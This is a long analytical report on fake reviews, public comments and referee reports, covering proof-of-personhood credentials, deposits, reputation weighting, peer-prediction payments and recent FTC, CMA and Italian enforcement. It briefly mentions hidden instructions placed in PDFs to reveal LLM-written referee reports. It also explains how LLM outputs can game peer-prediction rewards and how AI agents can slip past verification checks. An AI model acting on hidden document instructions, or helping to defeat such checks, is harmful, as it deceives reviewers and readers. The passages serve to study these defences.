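A purchase requirement also excludes some honest customers. Someone who walks into a restaurant and pays cash has no online order, and a guest who books directly with a hotel can't review it on Expedia. A patient may also not want a review site to know which clinic they visited.

Customers whose purchase fell through may have the most important warnings. Suppose 1,000 people order from a shop. The 900 who receive their goods would give it an average of 4.5 stars, and the 100 who receive nothing would give it one star. The shop's rating would be 4.5 if the site accepted reviews only for completed deliveries, but 4.15 if all 1,000 could post. A site can reduce this bias by accepting a payment record or a canceled order as proof, and by showing unverified reviews separately and leaving them out of the average.

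Which? recommends that sites require verification when it would exclude few people and need no extra information, such as when an online retailer already has the order records. In other cases, it argues that sites that choose weaker checks should moderate reviews more strictly.

Whistleblowers need a way to prove that they work somewhere without revealing who they are. Blind, a forum used mainly by technology workers, requires a work email address but hides the reviewer's identity from readers. Glassdoor, a larger site for employer reviews, doesn't require proof of employment. *How Verification Mechanisms Alter Cultural Signals in Employer Reviews* (Martirosvan and Kamdar, 2025) compared about 304,000 reviews of companies that appear on both sites. Glassdoor had a higher share of both five-star reviews (37.7%, against 22.0% on Blind) and one-star reviews (6.1%, against 4.1%).

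For Amazon as an employer, however, Blind had a higher share of one- and two-star reviews than Glassdoor (18.5% against 15.0%), so Blind's check of work emails doesn't seem to silence critics. The two sites attract different people, and employers sometimes encourage enthusiastic staff to post on Glassdoor, so verification may explain only part of the gap. A whistleblower whose employer has fired them and closed their email account can't pass Blind's check, and others may not trust the site to protect their address.

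### Provenance for referee reports and public comments

In peer review, an editor already knows who submitted a report but not whether that person read the manuscript. A journal could have referees work in its own software, which would record the pages they opened and each draft of the report. But a referee could retype an LLM's report, or have an AI agent open the pages and type. The journal would also monitor unpaid volunteers and exclude those who prefer to read on paper. ICML instead used hidden instructions in PDFs to show that a report had come from an LLM.

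Asking for the source of particular claims may be more practical. If a referee reports that a paper's code doesn't run, they can attach the error message and the steps that produced it, so the editor can repeat the test. This evidence is useful even if an LLM wrote the report.

Agencies could likewise let commenters attach records that support their factual claims, and keep those records confidential if necessary.

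For mass campaigns, the most useful evidence of where letters come from would be a record of consent. An agency could require organizers who submit letters in bulk to identify themselves and to record when each person agreed and to what text. It could then check a random sample. If 10% of 20,000 letters lacked consent, a sample of 50 would have a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of including at least one. But organizers can forge these records, as contractors did in the net neutrality campaign, so the agency would also have to contact the people in the sample. The South Coast air district got very few replies when it tried this.

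## Proving that each reviewer is one real person

An agency could ask commenters for proof of personhood instead of writing to them one at a time. This is a credential showing that an account belongs to a real person who holds only one such credential. A review site could ask for the same before it opens an account. Neither would need the person's name. Most existing checks either fail to limit people to one account or reveal more than the site needs to know.

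| Check | Is there a real person? | Only one account each? | Does the site learn who? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA puzzle | Doubtful, since AI can solve many of them | No | No |
| Code texted to a phone | Doubtful | No, because numbers are cheap | Sometimes |
| Photo of a passport | Yes, unless it is a forgery | Yes, if the site keeps a record | Yes |
| Proof of personhood | Yes | Yes, for each issuer | No |

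The issuer of the credential is the trusted authority that Douceur's networks lacked. Such a credential would also help with the problem Friedman and Resnick described, that people can easily discard one name and take another. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) notes that Friedman and Resnick proposed a remedy, a free name that its owner can't replace, and showed how to build it with standard cryptography.

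### Checking a credential without learning a name

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, sketch how this could work:

1. The issuer checks that an applicant is a person and hasn't enrolled before. The applicant's phone creates two linked numbers, a private key that never leaves the phone and a public key that the issuer adds to a list.
2. When the person opens an account on a review site, the phone proves that it holds a private key matching some public key on the list. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the site that this is true without revealing which public key it is.
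3. The phone also combines the private key with the site's name to compute a code, called a nullifier. The site stores the code.
4. If the same person tries to open a second account, the phone produces the same code and the site refuses.

The same phone produces a different code on each site. Nobody can work backward from a code to the key, so two sites can't use the credential to link a person's accounts, even with the issuer's help. The sites might still link the accounts through an email address or browser tracking.

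The phone could also compute a separate code for each restaurant. Each person could then review a restaurant only once, and the site couldn't use the codes to link that person's reviews of different restaurants. But the site would lose the shared reviewing patterns that Hooi and colleagues' search needs to find a broker's accounts.

Lost phones are a harder problem. If the issuer keeps no record of which key belongs to whom, it can't cancel the key on a lost phone, so a person who falsely reports a loss ends up with two working keys. Credentials that expire quickly limit the damage, but people then have to renew them more often.

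### Who could issue one

Governments already give most people a passport or tax number. An issuer can record that someone has used a passport to enroll without recording which key they received. Software can check the signed data on a passport chip, whereas AI can fake a photo of a driver's license. Kimery (2026), in *US Social Security becomes major test of digital identity at scale*, reports that Americans have 105 million online Social Security accounts, which rely on the identity services Login.gov and ID.me. This shows that document checks can reach many people, but not that they can be anonymous, because those services establish who each person is.

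The European Union's digital identity wallet is an app that stores official documents and lets the holder prove a single fact from them, such as their age. EU law requires member states to offer one by the end of 2026. A 2025 regulation listed in *Clear Human Web* (2026) sets out how services that rely on the wallet must register. A site could use the wallet as proof of personhood only if it could tell when two accounts belonged to the same holder.

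World ID uses the iris instead. The Orb, a spherical camera, scans a person's eyes and checks that nobody has already enrolled with them. Tools for Humanity, co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, developed it. About 13 million people had verified themselves by June 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Eightco (2026), an investor in the project, put the number at over 18 million that July, out of 39 million who had joined World's network. World's app is now available in more than 150 countries, but EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* reports that its "Proof of Human" still requires a visit to an Orb. Even if every verified person used the App Store, they would make up only about 2% of its 850 million weekly visitors.

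In a vouching network, existing members confirm that a newcomer is real, so no documents or cameras are needed. One program, SybilRank, starts from members known to be honest and follows short random chains of acquaintances. Few chains reach a cluster of fake accounts if only a few real people have vouched for it. But genuine newcomers also have few links, and *Manipulation-resistant reputation* cites work showing that attacks at the edge of the network defeat such methods. A person with separate circles of friends may also be able to get a credential from each. Working networks have been small. Ğ1, a cryptocurrency that admits people this way, had 2,590 members in April 2020, according to *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies* (2025).

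The simplest design is an event at which everyone enters an enclosed area, the doors shut, and each person receives one credential on the way out. If other cities hold their events at the same time, nobody can attend two. Organizers need no names or eye scans, but everyone has to attend in person, and has to keep attending if the credentials expire.

### Use so far

*Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (Axios, 2026) lists dating profiles on Tinder, video calls on Zoom and concert tickets among the uses of World ID. World added tools for banks and AI agents in October 2026, according to *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026). Neither list includes a review site, app store ratings or a government docket. Tinder comes closest, since it also has to deal with one party running many profiles, but Axios gives no figures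 on whether fake profiles became rarer.

Regulators have slowed World's growth. By June 2025 it had faced investigations in Germany and Argentina and bans in Spain and Hong Kong. The company told Fortune that it stores no personal or biometric data and that the verification information stays on the user's phone. Biometric Update reports that World offered people its cryptocurrency to enroll, and a digital rights activist has since called the basis of its success in Latin America dubious. Paying people to enroll may make credentials easier to rent, because people who signed up for the money may have no other use for them.

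### What it costs to rent a person

Even a perfect credential can't prevent its holder from letting someone else use it. This happened on Idena, a cryptocurrency network launched in 2019. Every one to three weeks, all its members had to solve six picture puzzles in the same two minutes, so hardly anyone could maintain more than one account. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024) found in *Compressed to 0* that bots failed to create fake accounts between August 2019 and May 2022, but "puppeteers" gained control of real people's accounts. At best, the puppeteers paid these people to keep solving the puzzles and hand over their private keys.

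By May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least 40% of Idena's accounts. Nikulin founded Idena and Berman holds its tokens, so they had little reason to exaggerate the problem. Idena had made it risky to buy an account outright, because the seller could still destroy it by withdrawing the savings locked in it. This didn't stop rentals, in which the real person stayed involved. Unlike Idena, review sites don't pay people to have an account, so renting might be less common there.

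*The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* proposes judging such systems by what an attacker pays for each extra credential. Whether a broker can afford that price depends on how many fake reviews each rented person's account can post before the site bans it. Suppose a broker earns $5 for each fake that stays up, roughly the lowest price Walsh found. The text is free, and each attempt carries an expected penalty of $0.50. When the site catches a fake, it bans the person's credential for good. If it catches a share c of fakes, an account posts 1 ÷ c reviews on average, including the one that gets it banned. The highest rent the broker can pay per person is then:

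(5 × (1 − c) − 0.50) ÷ c

| Share of fakes caught | Average reviews posted before a ban | Reviews that stay up | Highest rent that pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1 | $4 |
| 25% | 4 | 3 | $13 |
| 10% | 10 | 9 | $40 |

Idena's members could earn $2 to $14 for about half an hour's work every one to three weeks, which roughly indicates what it would cost to rent a member's identity. At $2 a person, a site must catch at least 64% of fake reviews to make them unprofitable, while at $14 it needs to catch only 24%.

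An ordinary account is much cheaper. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of what vendors charge to get a fake account past a text-message check, which averaged $0.12 for Amazon in the year to July 2025. If a broker can replace a banned account at that price, the site has to catch 88% of fakes to make them unprofitable. A personhood credential therefore makes bans more effective, but the site still has to find the fakes.

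The same index suggests that identity rules for SIM cards raise the price of fake accounts. A verification cost $4.93 on average in Japan and $0.26 in the United States. The Cambridge researchers attribute the difference to SIM costs and photo ID rules. But on many sites, a manipulator can register an account in a country where verification is cheap and use it anywhere. Vendors also resell accounts that have passed an identity check. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* found a Chinese-language wholesaler offering TikTok accounts that had passed China's real-name registration.

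For public comments, the number of people needed matters more than the rent. At $2 to $14 each, 20,000 comments like those sent to the South Coast air district would cost $40,000 to $280,000, which a well-funded campaign could afford. The 8.5 million comments that broadband companies paid for in 2017 would have cost at least $17 million, four times what they spent, and the organizers would have had to find 8.5 million willing people. A credential limit would also have stopped the student who filed over 7 million comments under made-up names.

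Adler and colleagues reply that people will hesitate to rent out their only credential, because doing so uses up their own account on that site and could get it banned. This argument is stronger for a site people use every week than for a docket they will never visit again. Requiring regular renewal in person would make renting more trouble, but payment can overcome that, as it did at Idena, where members were paid to come back for every session.

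Proof of personhood would have let through all the reviewers whom Amazon sellers recruited on Facebook, because they were real people, mostly using their own accounts. It also can't stop a person from pasting in AI text. It would add little to peer review, where the organizers already know who the reviewers are and the problem is how they use LLMs.

### What honest people would give up

About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures Adler and colleagues cite. A site that accepted only government-backed credentials would exclude them, along with some refugees and people whose papers have lapsed. Adler and colleagues suggest accepting several issuers, so that someone without a passport could use an iris scan or a vouching network. But a site that accepts three issuers has to allow up to three accounts per person, which is still far fewer than a broker can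 get with phone numbers.

An optional credential would exclude nobody, but readers might discount every review without one. An honest complaint from someone who had no credential, or distrusted all of them, would then be much less persuasive.

Eye scans raise a further privacy problem because people can't replace their irises as they would a stolen password. World tries to reduce this risk by storing a code derived from the iris instead of an image of it. World expects that determined attackers may fool or compromise some Orbs, according to its technical paper, which Ohlhaver and colleagues quote.

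Issuers would also gain power over who can speak. A hostile government could refuse credentials to its critics, or keep a private issuer's equipment out of the country. A dishonest issuer could secretly create credentials for people who don't exist, and the privacy protections would help hide them, because they prevent a site from identifying the credential it checks. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* asks of such central authorities, "Who verifies the verifier?" Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits and a choice of issuers. Auditors might notice a million invented people, but they could easily miss a few thousand among 18 million, which would be enough to distort most review pages.

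A nurse who wants to warn patients about a hospital is reassured by anonymity only if she believes the system provides it. Few reviewers can check a zero-knowledge proof themselves, so some may stay silent even if the system protects them perfectly.

### South Korea's real-name rule

A much more intrusive South Korean law, in force from 2007 to 2012, required people to verify their identity before posting on large websites. They could still use a nickname in public, but the authorities could trace them. The law aimed to reduce insults and false rumors, so studies of it measured abusive language rather than fake reviews.

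In *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, Cho and Kim compared political posts on two forums in the 60 days before and after the law took effect. One forum showed nicknames, while the other had always shown real names. The table gives the share of posts containing swear words, with the same periods of 2006 for comparison.

| Forum | Year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicknames | 2007 | 5.16% | 3.71% |
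| Nicknames | 2006, no law | 5.95% | 6.68% |
| Real names | 2007 | 4.66% | 4.71% |
| Real names | 2006, no law | 6.88% | 5.17% |

On the nickname forum, swearing fell by 1.5 percentage points in 2007 after rising by 0.7 points in the same period of 2006, so the law seems to have reduced it by 2.2 points. Cho and Kim conclude that the law worked to some extent. But the same calculation gives an increase of 1.8 points for the real-name forum, where the law should have changed little, so swings of about two points may be normal on political forums. Most large Korean sites had already checked identities before 2007, so the law may have mainly reminded people that the authorities could trace them.

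Other evidence is less favorable. Global Voices' *South Korea* (2012) cites a regulator's study in which malicious comments fell only from 13.9% of forum messages in 2007 to 13.0% a year later. Cho and Kwon (2015), in *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming*, studied 26 news sites during the 2012 election campaign, when some had already dropped the identity check. Abusive comments were no rarer on sites that kept the check, and it seemed to increase them. Comments were less often abusive when users chose to log in through a social media account, which showed other readers who was speaking. The sites and users made these choices themselves, so other differences between them could explain both results.

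The real-name law also put honest users' personal data at risk. In 2011, hackers reportedly stole the personal details of 35 million South Koreans from SK Communications. Inside Privacy says the law made the breach worse. If a site stored only nullifiers, hackers could not steal users' names from it.

In August 2012, South Korea's Constitutional Court unanimously struck down a law requiring real names online. The judges found that the law discouraged people from voicing dissent because they feared punishment, Lee (2012) reports in *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*. The court accepted the aim of preventing illegal posts but held that less restrictive means were available, according to CYRILLA's *Identity Verification System on Internet*. In 2021, the court rejected a real-name rule for news sites during election campaigns.

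The court has been more willing to accept mandatory identity checks on message boards run by public institutions, which are closer to a comment docket. It upheld them in 2022 by five votes to four, as Choi reports in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*.

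## Making reviewers and sellers risk something

Even with proof of personhood, a ban deters only people who want to keep using the site. Sites and governments can therefore add a stake, which the writer or beneficiary loses if the testimony proves false. ICML did this when it rejected the papers of reviewers who broke its AI rules. Few other systems control anything their writers want as much as an accepted paper, so they have to rely on money, a reviewer's standing or the law.

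### Deposits

Suppose a site holds a deposit D for each review and returns it after a few months unless it finds that the review is fake. A liar gains G from the fake, and the site catches a share q of fakes. Lying stops paying when the expected loss exceeds the gain:

q × D > G, or D > G ÷ q

This assumes that the liar keeps the gain even when caught, as a seller does if the extra sales come before the removal. For a broker who earns $5 per review, the deposit has to exceed:

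- $10 if the site catches half of all fakes
- $50 if it catches a tenth
- $500 if it catches one in a hundred.

Unlike a plain fee, a deposit can separate honest people from dishonest ones, because liars expect to lose it more often. A fee costs everyone the same, and in Spence's model such a cost can't separate the two groups.

But the site will sometimes take an honest reviewer's deposit by mistake. Suppose this happens to 1% of genuine reviews, and that an unpaid customer gets 20 cents' worth of satisfaction from posting one. The customer stops posting once the deposit passes $20, because the expected loss is then more than 20 cents. If the site catches a tenth of fakes, the broker carries on until the deposit reaches $50. Any deposit between $20 and $50 would therefore drive away the honest customer without deterring the broker.

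The broker leaves first only if the ratio of the two error-prone rates is large enough:

share of fakes punished ÷ share of genuine reviews punished > liar's gain ÷ honest reviewer's gain

In the example, the right-hand side is 25 ($5 ÷ $0.20), so a site that punishes 1% of genuine reviews would have to catch more than 25% of fakes. The real requirement is probably stricter, because a broker treats a locked-up $50 as a business expense and a student may not have the money.

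Taking a deposit from sellers makes more sense than taking one from reviewers, because sellers profit from the fakes and a marketplace already handles their takings. But a rival could frame a seller by buying clumsy five-star reviews for the seller's product, so that the site confiscates the deposit. At the £4 a review that Walsh found, ten would cost £40.

Real systems offer little direct evidence on deposits. Many economics and finance journals charge authors about $100 to $1,000 to submit a paper, but the author loses the same sum whether or not the paper is sound. IJCAI, a large AI conference, introduced a $100 fee for 2026 and waived it for papers whose authors had no other submission. This makes it expensive to flood the conference with papers, but the fee is also the same for honest and dishonest work.

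The best experiment on paying referees is Chetty, Saez and Sándor's *What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?* (2014), which randomly assigned 1,500 referees at the *Journal of Public Economics* to different deadlines and rewards. An offer of $100 for meeting a four-week deadline made referees faster but had little or no effect on the quality of their reports. An editor can see at once whether a report is late, but needs another expert to check whether it is careful.

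Token-based registries come closer to a true deposit. An applicant locks up digital tokens to get on a list, anyone can challenge the entry by locking up tokens too, and a vote decides who loses their tokens. Proof of Humanity, a registry of real people launched in 2021, worked roughly this way, with paid jurors. The refundable deposit was worth hundreds of dollars that year, and members could help people who couldn't afford it. Challengers could win the deposit by exposing a duplicate or invented person, or by pointing out an error in the submission, such as a faulty video, so an honest applicant could lose money through carelessness.

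### Weighting reviewers by their record

A site can instead give more weight to reviewers who have built up a good record. Those reviewers then risk losing standing that took effort to earn.

A well-known method is EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003) designed for file-sharing networks in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*. An account earns weight when others find it reliable, and their opinions count in proportion to their own weight. Suppose three accounts mark one another's reviews as useful:

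- A gives three marks to B and one to C
- B gives all its marks to A
- C gives all its marks to B.

Each account's marks are converted to shares, so giving a thousand marks brings no more influence than giving one. The site has checked A itself, so it reserves 20% of all weight for A and distributes the other 80% by the marks:

- A = 0.2 + 0.8 × B
- B = 0.8 × (0.75 × A + C)
- C = 0.8 × 0.25 × A

The solution is 51% for A, 39% for B and 10% for C. If A and B each give a café two stars and C gives it five, the plain average is 3.0 and the weighted average is 2.3.

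Suppose C's owner opens a fourth account, D, and has C and D mark only each other. Together they hold 38% of the weight, nearly four times what C had alone. But opening another thousand accounts would not raise that total, because weight can enter the group only through the mark A gave C. EigenTrust thus limits the weight a Sybil attacker can gain according to how much honest accounts trust the attacker, however many accounts the attacker controls.

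A manipulator who wants more weight has to earn it from honest accounts, and an LLM makes this cheaper by writing reviews that other users mark as useful. The deposit condition applies here too, with the cost of rebuilding the account in place of D. Suppose building a trusted account takes $100 of labor and the site catches a tenth of fakes. A fake review that earns $5 then isn't worth posting, because the expected loss is $10. If an LLM cuts the cost of building the account to $10, the expected loss falls to $1 and the same review becomes profitable.

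Brokers were already selling reviews by high-status reviewers before LLMs could help reviewers earn that status. Which? found brokers offering reviews from Yelp Elite members and Google Local Guides, and warns that such titles may lead readers to think a site has checked their holders more closely than it has. Until late 2022, Amazon published a leaderboard of its most prolific reviewers. Reporters linked many of them to suspected paid reviews, and consultants advised sellers to contact them, so the ranking may have served as a directory for people who wanted to buy praise.

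### Paying for agreement when nobody knows the truth

Unlike deposits and reliability scores, peer prediction is meant to work without a way to find out who lied. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed paying reviewers according to how well their reports predict other reviewers' reports.

Simply paying for agreement doesn't work, because people would give whatever answer is most common. A later design called the peer truth serum pays more for agreement on rarer answers. In the earlier invented example, a good product satisfies 60% of buyers enough for five stars and a bad one 20%. If half of all products are good, 40% of experiences deserve five stars. When a report matches that of one other reviewer of the same product, the site pays $1 divided by the answer's usual frequency. A match on five stars pays $2.50 (1 ÷ 0.4), and a match on a lower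 rating pays $1.67 (1 ÷ 0.6).

| Reviewer's own experience | Chance that another buyer's deserved five stars | Expected pay for reporting five stars | Expected pay for reporting a lower rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five stars | 50% | $1.25 | $0.83 |
| Lower | 33% | $0.83 | $1.11 |

Honest reporting pays the most in both rows, because a reviewer's own experience is evidence about the product and so about other people's experiences. An honest report pays $1.17 on average, compared with $1.00 for a random one.

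The scheme assumes that most other reviewers are honest, that reviewers have broadly similar tastes, and that they can't coordinate. If everyone agreed to report five stars, each would earn $2.50 until the site updated its frequencies. The scheme can also penalize the most valuable reports. For example, a customer who is the only one to notice that a heater overheats can expect to disagree with everyone else.

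Experiments have produced mixed results. In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues had people play a repeated online game in which each received a private clue and reported it. Most participants told the truth without peer prediction payments, but those who received them learned to coordinate on answers that revealed nothing. These payments may therefore do harm where honesty is already easy, as it is for most restaurant reviewers.

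A related method seems to have worked on an embarrassing subject. *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling* (John, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2012) surveyed over 2,000 psychologists. Some learned that a donation to a charity of their choice would depend on a truthfulness score, which an algorithm calculated by comparing people's answers with their predictions of everyone else's. That group admitted to questionable practices more often than the others. But the respondents were describing their own conduct and had no easy way to coordinate.

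LLMs let reviewers coordinate without ever contacting one another. Suppose some reviewers skip the product and report whatever one model suggests, and the model recommends five stars for 40% of products regardless of quality. Under the payments above:

- two copiers always match, and earn $2.00 each on average
- a copier compared with an honest reviewer earns $1.00, and so does the honest reviewer
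- two honest reviewers earn $1.17 each.

Once more than one reviewer in seven copies the model, copying earns a higher reward than honest reviewing, even without counting the time saved. This is because peer prediction rewards reviewers for drawing on any shared source of information, and a chatbot is a more consistent source than the experience they have in common.

*Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) offers a partial remedy. Its method scores a written review by how much it helps an LLM predict another review. One version gives no credit for what the LLM could have predicted from a summary of the paper. On ICLR reviews, human-written reviews scored higher than ones by GPT-4, which scored higher than ones by GPT-3.5. Both models are old, though. In the test by Fichtl and colleagues, GPT-5 raised more of the human reviewers' criticisms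 than another human did, so a reviewer who uses a newer model might score well without reading the paper.

### The American rule

The law can impose much larger losses than a website can. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a rule on reviews and testimonials in August 2024, and it took effect that October. It covers commercial reviews, so it doesn't apply to referee reports or docket comments. National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) lists six things it forbids:

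- writing, buying, selling or publishing fake reviews
- rewarding reviews on condition that they are positive or negative
- posting reviews by insiders who don't disclose their connection to the business
- running a supposedly independent review site that the business controls
- suppressing negative reviews through intimidation, or by presenting a selection as if it were complete
- buying or selling fake followers, views and similar signs of popularity.

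According to Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026), the FTC's rule treats AI-generated reviews as fake if they misrepresent the reviewer's existence or experience, and it also covers star ratings without text. The maximum civil penalty is $53,088 per violation. Businesses, brokers and individual owners can be liable, but a site that merely hosts other people's fake reviews is not.

The rule therefore doesn't cover some companies in the review business. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Charges Consumer Review Platform with Misrepresenting Product Reviews* discusses Sitejabber, a review site that the FTC accused of passing off ratings as the views of customers who had received their orders. The FTC relied on its general authority to act against deception, and the proposed order required no payment.

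Makers of AI writing tools also seem fairly safe from liability for fake reviews. In 2024 the FTC banned Rytr, an AI writing service, from offering to generate reviews. It reversed the ban in December 2025, following an executive order on AI from President Trump. Mondaq reports that the commission decided its complaint hadn't met the legal requirements and that the ban placed an undue burden on AI innovation. Users who post fake reviews remain liable.

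On the day it announced the reversal, the FTC announced warning letters to ten companies about possible violations of the rule, according to DLA Piper's *FTC issues consumer review warning letters and vacates AI consent order* (2025). It did not name the companies, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*. Formal cases followed in 2026.

| Business | What the FTC alleged about reviews | Outcome so far |
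|---|---|---|
| TruHeight, height supplements for children | Employees wrote several thousand five-star reviews; customers got free products for five stars | $4 million judgment, suspended after payment of $750,000 |
| Premium Home Service, home repairs | Staff and relatives posted five-star reviews of invented local firms; the company bought more | Lawsuit seeking civil penalties |
| Digital Forensics, help for victims of sextortion | Deceptive review practices | Court order halting the business for now |
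| Shein, clothing | Suppressed negative reviews | Proposed $100 million settlement |

The FTC charged TruHeight in April under both the new rule and older law. The order binds the company's two owners, who share the debt. The FTC reports that the final order cut the amount they actually have to pay because they couldn't afford the rest. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* describes the Premium Home Service suit, which names the owner and alleges that the company had no technicians and attached pictures of real people to invented reviews.

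In the other two cases, reviews were a smaller part of the alleged deception. The complaint against Digital Forensics, summarized by Smalley (2026) in *FTC*, alleges that the company took at least $60 million from people facing blackmail over sexual images. Newsroom America's *FTC Sues Digital Forensics Over Alleged Sextortion Relief Scheme* (2026) mentions the review practices without giving details. *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that the Shein settlement also covers delivery times and the origin of the company's cotton, and that Shein disputes parts of the FTC's account. The settlement was still only a proposal in early December, according to Hooke (2026) in *Shopped at Shein?*. None of these cases depended on whether AI had written the reviews.

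### Britain and Italy

British law goes further by making sites responsible for the reviews they publish. Since April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has banned fake reviews, paid reviews that aren't clearly labelled, and displays that hide negative reviews or give a misleading star rating. Anyone who publishes reviews must also take "reasonable and proportionate steps" against fakes. Cripps' *Fake reviews you could be fined even if innocent* explains that regulators expect more of larger and riskier platforms.

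The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court. In March 2026 it opened five investigations, which TLT's *CMA steps up its crackdown on fake and misleading reviews* (2026) calls the first formal fake-review cases under the act. According to the CMA's *Fake and misleading reviews*, they concern:

- Autotrader and Feefo, over whether one-star reviews went unpublished
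- Dignity, a funeral company, over whether it asked staff to write praise
- Just Eat, over whether its system inflated some star ratings
- Pasta Evangelists, over whether it offered discounts for five-star reviews.

Dignity's turnover is £326.3 million, so its maximum fine would be about £33 million. But the CMA hasn't concluded that any of the five broke the law. It had expected to report on the cases in September, but all five were still open in mid-October (Cochrane, 2026, *Direct consumer enforcement*). By then, the CMA had settled seven cases under its new powers, all about pricing.

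In March 2026 Italy's competition authority fined Trustpilot €4 million. It found that the company hadn't adequately checked whether reviews were authentic, including some it labeled as verified (Italian Competition Authority, *Trustpilot to pay a €4 million fine for unfair commercial practice*, 2026). It also objected that businesses could choose which customers to invite to leave reviews, which makes a rating less representative even if every review is honest. Trustpilot (2026) strongly disagrees with the finding and said it would appeal.

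BDK Advokati's *Misleading practices on digital platforms* reports that Trustpilot hosts profiles of over 1.27 million businesses, so the fine is modest, at about €3 per profile. The damage to Trustpilot's reputation may matter more, since businesses pay the company to help them look trustworthy.

### Whether the risk is high enough

The maximum American penalty is far larger than the gain from a fake review, but a rough calculation suggests that the expected penalty is much smaller. Suppose the FTC brought five cases a year under its rule, which is faster than its pace so far, and only 1,500 sellers were buying or writing fake reviews. Sherry He and colleagues found about that many products in nine months of watching Facebook groups. A seller's chance of facing a case would then be one in 300 a year.

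If TruHeight's "several thousand" reviews numbered 3,000, the $750,000 payment comes to $250 per review, and some of that was for its health claims. The expected penalty for each fake is then:

- at TruHeight's rate, $250 ÷ 300 = $0.83
- at the legal maximum, $53,088 ÷ 300 = $177.

A business that pays a broker $5 for a review presumably expects to gain more than that, so another 83 cents would deter only the least profitable purchases. A realistic chance of the maximum penalty would deter nearly everyone. But if 53,000 sellers were buying fakes, even the maximum would add only $5. The guess of 1,500 sellers is certainly too low for all American commerce, so the law probably does little to deter determined cheats.

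Companies with a reputation to protect may change their practices after only an advisory letter. The CMA checked over 100 firms that publish reviews and sent such letters to 54. It reports that 90% of them made changes, although it doesn't say whether fake reviews became rarer. According to the National Law Review, American businesses also face private class actions over similar conduct in Florida, California and Illinois, so the FTC isn't the only source of risk.

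Being abroad protects some offenders more than others. Shein is based in Singapore and Trustpilot in Denmark, but both do business openly in the countries that pursued them and would lose customers by ignoring a ruling. Premium Home Service allegedly used call staff overseas, but prosecutors could sue its owner. A broker who takes orders over Telegram under a false name has no local assets to seize, and neither does a small overseas seller who can abandon one Amazon store and open another.

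Osborne says the trade in fake reviews is hard to stop in Canada partly because so many participants are outside the country. Honest sellers are also tempted to buy reviews because they have no other remedy against rivals who cheat. Osborne therefore proposes requiring the companies within Canada's reach to act. Marketplaces would have to detect and report fraud, and to suspend offenders or lower their products in search results. Social networks would have to block search terms that lead to review groups. Canada's Competition Bureau is investigating whether Amazon has a "business interest" in leaving fake reviews up, but has made no finding against the company.
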